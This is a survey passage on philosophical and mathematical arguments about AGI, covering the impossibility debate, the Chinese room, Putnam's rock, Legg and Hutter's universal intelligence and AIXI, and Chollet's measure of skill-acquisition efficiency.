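Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument and replies to it. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. In their view no such model is possible, because the brain is a complex system whose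 behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and because averaging over time or space loses information. They add that the errors of any approximate model will grow exponentially.

Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown, at most, that nobody can model complex systems fully with present-day mathematics. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, but they give no comparable proof. They rely on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future revolution in mathematics. One of the textbooks they cite even describes complex systems as algorithmic.

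Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He also denies that AGI requires a perfect model of a brain. He argues that people miss puns, respond badly in emergencies and crash cars, yet get by with partial models of a world that is a complex system. An artificial system only has to fall within the range of human ability.

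His point about perfection is the more damaging one. Small differences between a brain and a model of it may well grow quickly, but so may small differences between two brains, and nobody infers that one of them must be unintelligent. Turing made a similar point when he noted that a digital computer could imitate a differential analyser without predicting its exact answers. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation.

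### What the Church–Turing thesis leaves open

The Church–Turing thesis concerns only what a human clerk can calculate by rote, so it does not refute the arguments that minds are not captured by Turing computation. Some people think it does, because they take it to mean that a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can. The philosopher Jack Copeland shows in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that this is a misreading, and that Turing proved nothing about the limits of machines in general. The agreement between Turing's, Church's and Post's definitions is likewise evidence about what the clerk can calculate, not about what a brain or some other physical process can do.

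To show that the difference matters, Copeland describes an imaginary machine that represents real numbers by quantities of electric charge. Given two numbers, it reverses the sign of one charge, adds it to the other and tests whether any charge is left. It prints 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 if not. No Turing machine can do this for every pair of numbers, even if it receives a program for generating the digits of each. However many digits agree, a later pair may differ, and no finite amount of checking can rule that out in general. In 1939, Turing himself described oracle machines, which are Turing machines with an extra component that supplies, by unspecified means, the values of a function that no Turing machine can compute.

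The charge machine works only if charge varies continuously and the machine can detect any difference, however small. The philosopher David Chalmers objected to such proposals on the grounds that background noise swamps all differences below a certain size. A Turing machine that calculated slightly more precisely than that would do as well as the physical system. Copeland replies that there might be a suitable program for each level of noise but no single program that works for all of them. Nobody has found a physical process that behaves in this way, and Copeland regards the matter as an open empirical question.

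His criticism applies to people on both sides of the debate about AI. Newell argued in 1980 that a universal system can become generally intelligent because it can be instructed to act as any other system. This follows only if Turing machines can compute every function that intelligent systems rely on, and Newell wrongly believed that Turing and Church had established this. John Searle, a prominent opponent of AI, made the same mistake when he argued that a digital computer can certainly simulate a brain. Deutsch's argument does better because it begins with a claim about physical systems. The case that some program could reproduce a human mind therefore depends on physics and not on the Church–Turing thesis alone.

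Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, conjecture that living things exploit something uncomputable. They describe the Church–Turing thesis more broadly than Copeland would allow, as a limit on every form of computation and perhaps on every mechanism. Their main example is agency, which they define as a system's capacity to determine to some extent what it will do. If every cognitive process is computable, they argue, each state of the system follows mechanically from the one before, and nothing is left for the system to decide. An uncomputable influence might leave it something to decide, but that influence would have to be very small, because an organism cannot survive without regular and reliable responses to its surroundings.

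One of their examples comes from robotics, where researchers used an evolutionary search to design circuits directly on a configurable transistor chip. The circuits could steer robots by sight, but they worked much less well on another chip, or even on another part of the same chip, because they depended on physical peculiarities of the place where they had evolved. When the researchers analysed the circuits and wrote equivalent algorithms, the algorithms did not reproduce the behaviour.

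This shows that a mechanism may depend on physical details that are hard to identify, but not that those details are uncomputable, since a sufficiently detailed simulation might reproduce them. The argument about agency also conflates computability with determinism. An oracle machine can solve problems that no Turing machine can, but its next state can still follow strictly from its present one. Randomness would remove determinism without giving anybody control over the result, and a Turing machine that can toss coins still cannot reliably compute any function that an ordinary one cannot. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands call their proposal a conjecture and acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated undecidability outside mathematics.

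### The Chinese room and the systems reply

In 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave appropriate responses throughout a conversation, but he denied that it understood them. He expected that better programs could supply what was missing, whereas Searle had argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program could.

Searle imagines sitting in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes other symbols out. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese and does not know that the symbols are questions. He is doing everything that a computer running the instructions as a program would do. He concludes that a computer would not understand Chinese merely by running the program,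 because rules about the shapes of symbols cannot give their meaning.

According to the systems reply, understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the man in the room, the instructions, the stored symbols and the notes he makes as he works. A single neuron does not understand English, but people do not conclude that the whole brain doesn't either. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

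Defenders of the systems reply can answer that if Searle memorised the program, his head would contain two sets of beliefs. If someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no. If someone asks in Chinese, the program produces a fluent yes, and its answers may show no knowledge of Searle's own life. It is not obvious that Searle would have to share the program's understanding. His thought experiment shows that the person carrying out the steps need not understand Chinese, but it does not rule out that something else does.

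Searle also observed that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Rapaport thinks information processing is different, because a simulation of it can actually process information. For example, a computer that simulates an adding machine really adds. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like addition or more like a storm.

The thought experiment puts no limit on performance, since the room answers every question as well as a native speaker would. Even if Searle is right, a computer could meet any definition of AGI that requires only behaviour. Copeland notes that the argument works only for programs that a person could carry out by hand, so it would not apply to a machine with an oracle.

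### Putnam's rock

The Chinese room argument depends on there being a fact about which program a system is running. Putnam challenged this in *Representation and Reality* (1988) by arguing that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and no unlimited tape.

An automaton that alternates between states A and B every second goes through ABABAB in six seconds. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms are moving and its surroundings keep affecting it, so its states during those six seconds can be labelled r1 to r6. If "A" is defined as being in r1, r3 or r5, and "B" as being in r2, r4 or r6, then the rock has also gone through ABABAB. The same method works for far more complicated automata, as long as they receive no input. For automata that do receive input, Putnam argued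 that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that would produce those outputs from those inputs.

If Putnam is right, saying that a brain or a computer runs a particular program means very little. Anyone who believes that running the right program is enough for a mind would then have to accept that rocks have minds, at least if the program needs no input.

Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam had matched only the states the rock actually went through. An automaton's table also specifies what would happen in states that never occur on a given run, and after inputs it never receives. A system implements the automaton only if its parts would cause all those transitions. If the rock had been slightly warmer at the start, it would have been in none of the states r1 to r6, and Putnam's definitions would not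 cover what came next.

Chalmers found this condition too weak on its own, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with different settings could satisfy it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore added a requirement about the system's internal parts. The state of a computer or a brain combines the states of many components that affect one another in particular ways. A physical system that implements the same computation must have a separate part for each component, and these parts must affect one another in the corresponding ways. There is no reason to think that a rock meets this requirement for a program as complex as a mind.

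Putnam's rock argument resembles the claim that the digits of π are Turing-complete because they contain every answer somewhere. Whoever sorts the rock's states into A and B must already know what the automaton does, so that person has done all the computing. Chalmers's conditions also explain why an unprogrammed universal machine does not implement every program it could run. The machine's parts do not affect one another in the way a program requires until that program is on its tape.

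### Computing the same function in a different way

Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, accept that every human ability is computable and that a program could have a mind, but they do not think a Turing machine is a good model of how people think. They accept the Church–Turing thesis and do not believe any system computes functions that Turing machines cannot. However, they argue that systems that compute the same functions can differ in expressive power, meaning the processes and structures they can represent.

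A standard Turing machine receives one finite input, works undisturbed and gives one finite output. Petters and Jung list seven features that this leaves out:

- interaction with the outside world while the computation is under way;
- several processes running at once;
- processes that are meant never to end, such as an operating system;
- real time, since a count of steps is not a duration;
- richer input, for example from cameras and other sensors;
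- true randomness;
- programs that examine their own workings.

A standard Turing machine that is asked two questions has no record of the first when it receives the second. A device with a lasting memory can recall earlier questions, keep count of the most common ones and change its answers based on experience. Likewise, a computer with a clock can recognise a double-click by measuring the time between two clicks. Petters and Jung compare the computations covered by the Church–Turing thesis to bricks, which may all be equivalent for building purposes without making all houses equivalent.

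Some of the differences Petters and Jung list are smaller than they suggest. A Turing machine can take the whole history of an interaction as its input and compute the next response. A universal machine can also work on a description of any program, including its own, although Petters and Jung say that a Turing machine cannot examine itself. They use this supposed limit against Searle, arguing that a self-examining program might contain meaning and that his argument does not extend to it. But they concede that a Turing machine may be able to simulate all the elementary steps of such programs. If so, a person in Searle's Chinese room could carry out those steps by hand, and Searle would raise the same objection.

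Their other examples matter more for human-like intelligence than for human-level intelligence. In many psychology experiments, the researcher chooses what a participant sees next and treats each trial as independent of the last. In ordinary life, people's own actions largely determine what they see next. They also have to manage several tasks at once and decide when an interruption deserves attention. A program might reach the same final answers as a person without doing any of this, and so perform at human level on those tasks while being a poor explanation of how people do them.

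Rapaport describes this difference as a spectrum. Simulation is at one end, where one system computes the same function as another by any method. Emulation is at the other end, where it also uses the same algorithm and perhaps even organises its data in the same way. A universal machine can emulate another Turing machine because it carries out that machine's own instructions. It could therefore follow the same steps as a human mind if those steps form a program and somebody discovers them.

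Even then, some physical differences would remain. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands give the example of a system in which many cells change at once. A universal machine can calculate every state of that system, but it has to work through the cells one at a time.

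## Intelligence as success across all computable environments

Petters and Jung objected that a standard Turing machine works undisturbed on a single input. One influential definition of intelligence is instead based on interaction. It scores an agent by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. The definition uses a universal Turing machine to measure simplicity, but the agent itself does not have to be universal.

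### From a sentence to a formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' and AI researchers' definitions of intelligence have in common. They concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions that come closest to a consensus.

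To make the sentence exact, Legg and Hutter used the reinforcement learning framework, from the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The agent sends an action to its environment, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

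The framework does not restrict what is inside the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing keys. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. A game of chess, for example, is an environment that rewards winning.

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be all those whose behaviour a Turing machine can compute. These may involve chance, because a machine can calculate the probabilities of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. Without the restriction to computable environments, most environments would have no finite description and little structure to learn from. They also cap the total reward in any environment at 1, so that they don't have to decide how much less a distant reward should count than an immediate one. A common way to set that discount is to multiply a reward's value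 by 0.95 for each step of delay, which gives an agent little reason to plan more than about twenty steps ahead.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

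The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. The full definition is

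Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the permitted environments, and

- π is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1;
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity;
- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

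The weights depend only on how long a description each environment needs, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment with an elaborate structure could still give the maximum reward for any action.

### A case with three environments

If there were only three environments, A, B and C, with shortest descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in A (weight 1/2) | Reward in B (weight 1/4) | Reward in C (weight 1/8) | Universal intelligence |
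|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Unprogrammed universal machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generalist narrowly beats the specialist. If it earned 0.55 in each environment instead of 0.6, its score would be about 0.48 and the specialist would win. A specialist can therefore do well if its one environment is simple enough. Deep Blue lacks this advantage because chess takes many bits to describe and so has a small weight. Legg and Hutter think Deep Blue would score below a very basic learner that only records which actions have brought reward after each observation.

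The unprogrammed universal machine scores 0. (Across the full set of environments, it would score slightly above 0, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does.) Loading the generalist's program into the machine raises its score to 0.525 but makes it no more universal. "Universal" in "universal intelligence" describes the measure rather than the agent, because the measure covers all computable environments.

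### AIXI, the highest-scoring agent

In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent with the highest possible score. AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. If a universal machine reads random bits from coin tosses, the chance that it runs a particular program of *n* bits is 2^(−*n*), so it is much more likely to run a given short program than a given long one. Solomonoff's prior assigns each string the probability that this machine's output will begin with it. When someone uses this prior to predict a computable sequence of zeros and ones, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

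AIXI extends this method from prediction to action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it as the agent that acts optimally when its beliefs about the environment start from such a prior. In the case with three environments, suppose the agent has two buttons. Environment A always rewards the left button, B always rewards the right, and C alternates between them, starting with the right. The weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so the agent initially gives A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. It presses left, which has a 4/7 chance of a reward. If no reward comes, it can rule out A, and B is now twice as likely as C, so it presses right, which has a 2/3 chance of a reward. AIXI would do the same with infinitely many environments, while also considering every possible future course of the interaction.

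No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its task requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those may still be running, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine whether they will ever finish. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs without establishing that it has found the shortest. Legg and Hutter add that even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be practically infeasible.

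A program can still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for a version of the measure that gives later rewards less and less weight. For example, an agent could follow a table of what AIXI would do in every possible situation during the first million steps, then repeat one action forever. If the table covers enough steps, the rewards the agent misses afterwards hardly affect its score. The table is finite, and the agent need not be able to simulate any other machine. Universality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score.

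The table would be impossibly large, and no program could work out its entries for every number of steps, but it would still count as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this. The philosopher Ned Block had argued that behaviour is not enough for intelligence, using the example of a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its replies. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether an agent works in a clever way or is absurdly inefficient, as long as it succeeds. Their definition therefore doesn't require intelligence to be human-like or human-level. They were unsure how well people would score, because the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

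The definition sets no threshold for AGI, so *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the score as a continuum that runs through AGI and superintelligence to AIXI, the ideal agent, at the top. This scale can be useful even though critics who call the definition infeasible are right that nobody can build AIXI.

Researchers have also changed the ideal agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces an agent that does not need a model of its environment and works with approximate totals of future reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how to replace rewards with other goals if the function expressing the goal is continuous. This helps with a difficulty raised by Legg and Hutter, who acknowledge that the physical universe does not provide rewards and that it would be more accurate to separate the environment from whatever judges the agent's success.

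### The choice of reference machine

The description lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits in the three-environment case depend on the reference machine. Another universal machine might describe C in one bit, B in two and A in three, which would reverse the weights. The specialist's score would then fall from 0.5 to 0.125 while the generalist's stayed at 0.525, even though neither agent's behaviour had changed.

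The choice of reference machine matters less for Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to an object's complexity. An increase of 10 bits is trivial for an object with a complexity of a million bits. But an environment's weight in the formula halves with every bit, so the same 10 bits can divide it by 1,024. Legg and Hutter recognised that this could change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

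Leike and Hutter show how large the effect can be. The generalist kept its score when the weights changed because it earned the same reward everywhere, but no agent can do that in the full set of environments. For any agent with a fixed first action, there is a simple environment where that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, so that the agent scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter apply this construction to AIXI.

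Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI can behave foolishly if it starts with a bad prior. To construct one example, the *dogmatic prior*, they take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no further reward once it deviates. They then choose a reference machine that makes this environment very probable. As long as AIXI follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in a world without the punishment, so it never learns whether deviating would actually end its rewards.

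The punishing environment has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and all other environments share the remaining ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, AIXI can expect at most about 0.0099 from deviating, so it conforms whenever it expects more than 0.01 from conforming. In a task that rewards each correct guess of a zero or a one, it could get stuck on a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

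Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* scrambles the effects of actions so thoroughly that every action looks equally good to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

The dogmatic prior implies that an AIXI built with one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a scale built with another. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen scale. An unprogrammed universal machine, which does nothing, would therefore be nearly as intelligent as possible on some scales. This does not show that universality is sufficient for intelligence, because a brick would score just as well.

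The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but a natural one is difficult to define. Requiring the machine to be small doesn't single one out, because researchers have found many small universal machines. Another suggestion is to accept a machine only if it and some ordinary machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. This may not exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate an ordinary one when ε is 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction can also be fairly short if the imposed policy is simple. Somebody would also have to choose the ordinary machine first. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that the score is entirely subjective without a principled way to choose the machine.

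AIXI has trouble with bad priors because it does not explore enough to correct them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes extra exploration as a remedy. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly selects an environment according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Leike and Hutter caution that thorough exploration may require actions the agent expects to be disastrous. Exploration also changes only the agent, so it does not settle which reference machine should define the scale for measuring intelligence.

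Others object to using these weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up the results assumes that success is comparable across environments. If it is not, choosing a better reference machine will not help.

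### Solomonoff's prior and the lambda calculus

The choice of formal system may also matter. In *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal*, Demski claims that a universal machine gives a better guarantee than the lambda calculus, using Solomonoff's prior as the example. However much data there is, the total loss of Solomonoff's prior exceeds that of the best computable prior by at most a constant. Demski thinks the lambda calculus can guarantee only that the loss stays within a constant multiple of the best prior's loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant is 50 bits and the multiple is 1.1. When the best prior has lost 1,000 bits, the limit is 1,050 bits for the universal machine and 1,100 for the lambda calculus. When it has lost a million, the limits are 1,000,050 and 1,100,000.

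Demski's reason is that once a universal Turing machine has read another machine's program, it can be locked into treating every later bit as that machine would. A lambda term can also simulate the other machine, with functions standing for 0 and 1, but nothing forces later input to consist only of those two functions. For example, a single compact term could stand for a hundred zeros. Demski argues that this flexibility, though it looks like an advantage, prevents the prior from learning exactly the pattern in the other machine. A universal Turing machine can also compress a hundred zeros, but only as a separate hypothesis.

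One commenter replied with a different construction, in which each lambda term describes a whole method of prediction and its weight shrinks exponentially with the number of variables and operations in it. The prior is the weighted mixture of these methods. If the best method has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture does at most 10 bits worse than that method, so the extra loss is bounded by a constant after all. The commenter who favoured a probabilistic lambda calculus thought the original comparison unfair, because ordinary lambda terms are finite while the Turing machines behind Solomonoff's prior can read an endless stream of random bits.

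The first reply seems right. Leike and Hutter describe the same two constructions for Turing machines and treat them as equivalent. One mixes a list of hypotheses, and the other feeds a machine random bits. Demski's argument may hold for a prior in which lambda terms encode the data directly, but it does not show that every prior based on the lambda calculus is weaker.

### Turning the measure into a test

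Several researchers have tried to build usable tests from the same mathematics. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the term universal psychometrics for the wider project of measuring the mental abilities of any agent, whether human, animal or machine. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published an early test, the C-test, in 1998. Test-takers supply the missing letters in sequences of known complexity. For example, *a, d, g, j* continues with *m* and has a complexity of 9, while *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* continues with *g* and has a complexity of 12.

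The C-test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's computable alternative, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore counts as 30 bits. A search doesn't have to wait indefinitely for a short program to finish, because after enough steps its total exceeds that of a longer but faster program. The test also excludes ambiguous questions, such as how to continue the sequence *a, b, b, c, c*. The next letter could be *c* if each letter appears once more than the last, or *d* if every letter after *a* appears twice. Legg and Hutter note that excluding such questions also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Their main criticism is that the test taker only observes sequences and never has to act.

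*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a test that generates programs at random, runs each one as an interactive environment, and averages the rewards that an agent earns. Short programs turn up more often, so the average needs no further weighting. The reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight symbols that moves a pointer along a row of cells and changes the numbers in them. Some programs would never stop, so the test discards any that take more than 1,000 steps in a turn. About 90 per cent stay within the limit. A random bit in each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

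BF is easy to sample from, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of reference machine affects the result. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour those that are easy to describe with logical rules. A machine that simulated the physical world might give the most useful scores, but would be much harder to build. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) avoids the reference machine by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, but somebody has to choose the tasks and their weights.

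*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the reference machine. Its programs are prompts in ordinary English, and a prompt's length in bits is shorter if the model assigns higher probability to its words. This changes which sequences count as simple. For example, the sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F consists of the first letters of the symbols for the chemical elements. A short BF program could hardly produce it without containing the list, but a language model needs only a few words. Hernández-Orallo measures a sequence's difficulty as the length in bits of the shortest hint that lets the reference model continue it, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes in doing so.

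An AI system invented 151 sequences, and 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, as the reference machine. Twelve language models then took the test. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean success always fell as difficulty rose. Counting only the bits in the hint gave −0.78, so running time contributed little. Counting only the bits in the visible part of the sequence still gave −0.68. The strongest model, GPT-5.6-sol, had an estimated success rate below one in three on items above about 190 bits, and the hardest item was rated at 380. A weak model can thus help set questions that much stronger models usually get wrong.

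The bits still depend on the reference machine. Difficulties measured with the smaller Qwen3-8B were generally higher for the same items, and it solved too few of the hardest ones to test the strongest models properly. Hernández-Orallo also acknowledges that the sequences are in English and dominated by Western culture. Such sequences may be reasonable in a test for systems that will work among people, but they give up some of the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted from universal computation.

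### Whether anyone can certify general intelligence

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system AGI means nothing unless one specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar's definition has nine conditions, including success on most tasks, quick learning, benefit from earlier tasks and robustness to small changes. A system may meet them all for one mix of tasks and fail for another, much as the specialist's score fell when the weights changed. Legg and Hutter's definition specifies such a mix only once someone has chosen a reference machine.

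Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose the standard permits failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of the mix changes, the system will fail on at most 3 per cent and still pass. A tiny change can therefore matter only to a system that barely passes.

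Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether that system is AGI. The theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. This applies to AGI because whether a system is AGI depends only on its behaviour. A system therefore could not reliably certify itself or its successors as AGI, and any plan for self-improving AI that depended on such certification would be ill-posed.

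However, Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's systems have limited time. The proof treats a system that exceeds its limit as a computation that never ends, but a tester can stop the system when its time is up and record a failure. If the list of tasks is finite and the scoring is computable, the tester could in principle check every task. Even if there are infinitely many tasks, the tester could check enough to cover 99.9 per cent of the mix, provided their frequencies are known. For a condition such as success on most tasks, that would settle every case except systems that score within a tenth of a percentage point of the pass mark.

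Testing may still take far too long, and we may not know how often each task will occur in practice. These are serious obstacles to certification, but they do not follow from Rice's theorem. For systems with unlimited time, the theorem would rule out a method that works for every system, but someone might still prove that a particular system passes.

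## Intelligence as efficient learning of new tasks

Legg and Hutter would count a huge table of AIXI's actions as highly intelligent, because their measure depends only on what an agent achieves. Other researchers think that how a system acquired its abilities also matters. To them, such a table reflects the intelligence of whoever filled it in. They define intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks efficiently.

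### Buying skill

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they want by building their own knowledge into a system or training it on unlimited data. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, using an ability that would also have let them learn many other things. A chess program may play better without any such ability, because its programmers did the learning. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it consists of learning a broad range of new tasks.

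Chollet can therefore answer the complaint that critics stop calling a feat intelligent as soon as a machine manages it. In his view, the intelligence lay in the researchers who created the program, and the program is only their product. He accepts that skill is the right measure when someone simply wants a particular task done.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical reason for defining intelligence by learning. Such a definition has an obvious measure, how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, whereas a definition based on performance requires an ever-growing collection of tests.

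### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the *skill programs* it produces, each of which handles one task. During training, the system sees examples of the task, receives feedback and generates a program. The evaluation then tests that program on new situations, without further help from the system. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and each finished network is a skill program.

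On this definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. It depends on four things:

- The *scope* is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that reflects its importance.
- *Priors* are the share of a task's solution that the system already has at the start.
- *Experience* is the relevant and new information that the system receives in training, as a proportion of the solution's length.
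- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that is missing both from the initial system and from the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

All of these shares are ratios of Kolmogorov complexities. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the possible courses of training, weighted by their probability, and then over the tasks in the scope. A course of training that does not lead to sufficient skill contributes nothing.

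Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of the four. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line labelled "true" or "false". In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the short rule "true if greater than 0" fits perfectly. But it mislabels a new point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled the new point correctly. The shortest program that fits the training data can therefore lack information needed for new cases.

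Two systems can reach the same skill and still differ in intelligence. Suppose the shortest adequate program for a game is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 200 bits of it. They take the same hundred lessons and end up playing equally well. The quick learner absorbs the other 800 bits in the first ten lessons and gets nothing new from the remaining ninety, so its experience totals 800 bits. The slow learner repeatedly fails to absorb what it sees, and information it still lacks counts as experience each time it reappears, so its experience totals 1,800 bits. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and value and skill are both 1, the scores are as follows.

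| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| System with the whole solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprogrammed universal machine | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The system with the solution built in plays as well as the two learners but scores nothing, because it had nothing left to learn.

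The unprogrammed universal machine scores zero because no amount of training leads it to produce a skill program, even though it can run all of them, including the best one for each task. Chollet assumes that all the programs run on a universal Turing machine, and for him intelligence lies in finding a suitable program. A learner also doesn't need to be universal, because it only has to generate programs for the tasks in its scope.

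The universal machine could run a program that tries every possible skill program, from the shortest upwards, until one fits the training examples. This would work on some tasks, but on others it would settle on rules like "true if greater than 0". The search might also take longer than the age of the universe, and the formula does not penalise slowness, because it measures priors and experience as amounts of information. Chollet suggests that researchers could add terms for computing, time, energy and risk.

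Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research and test design, and says other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The built-in solution illustrates this doubt, since many people would call a system intelligent if it could already do everything a doctor or an engineer does, even if it had stopped learning.

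### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, an AI researcher who designed the reasoning system NARS, also puts learning at the centre but focuses on learning with limited resources. Under the definition in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a system that processes information is intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings despite having too little knowledge and too few resources. The system has a fixed amount of processing power and memory. New tasks can arrive at any moment, often with deadlines, and they may concern anything, including evidence that contradicts the system's existing knowledge.

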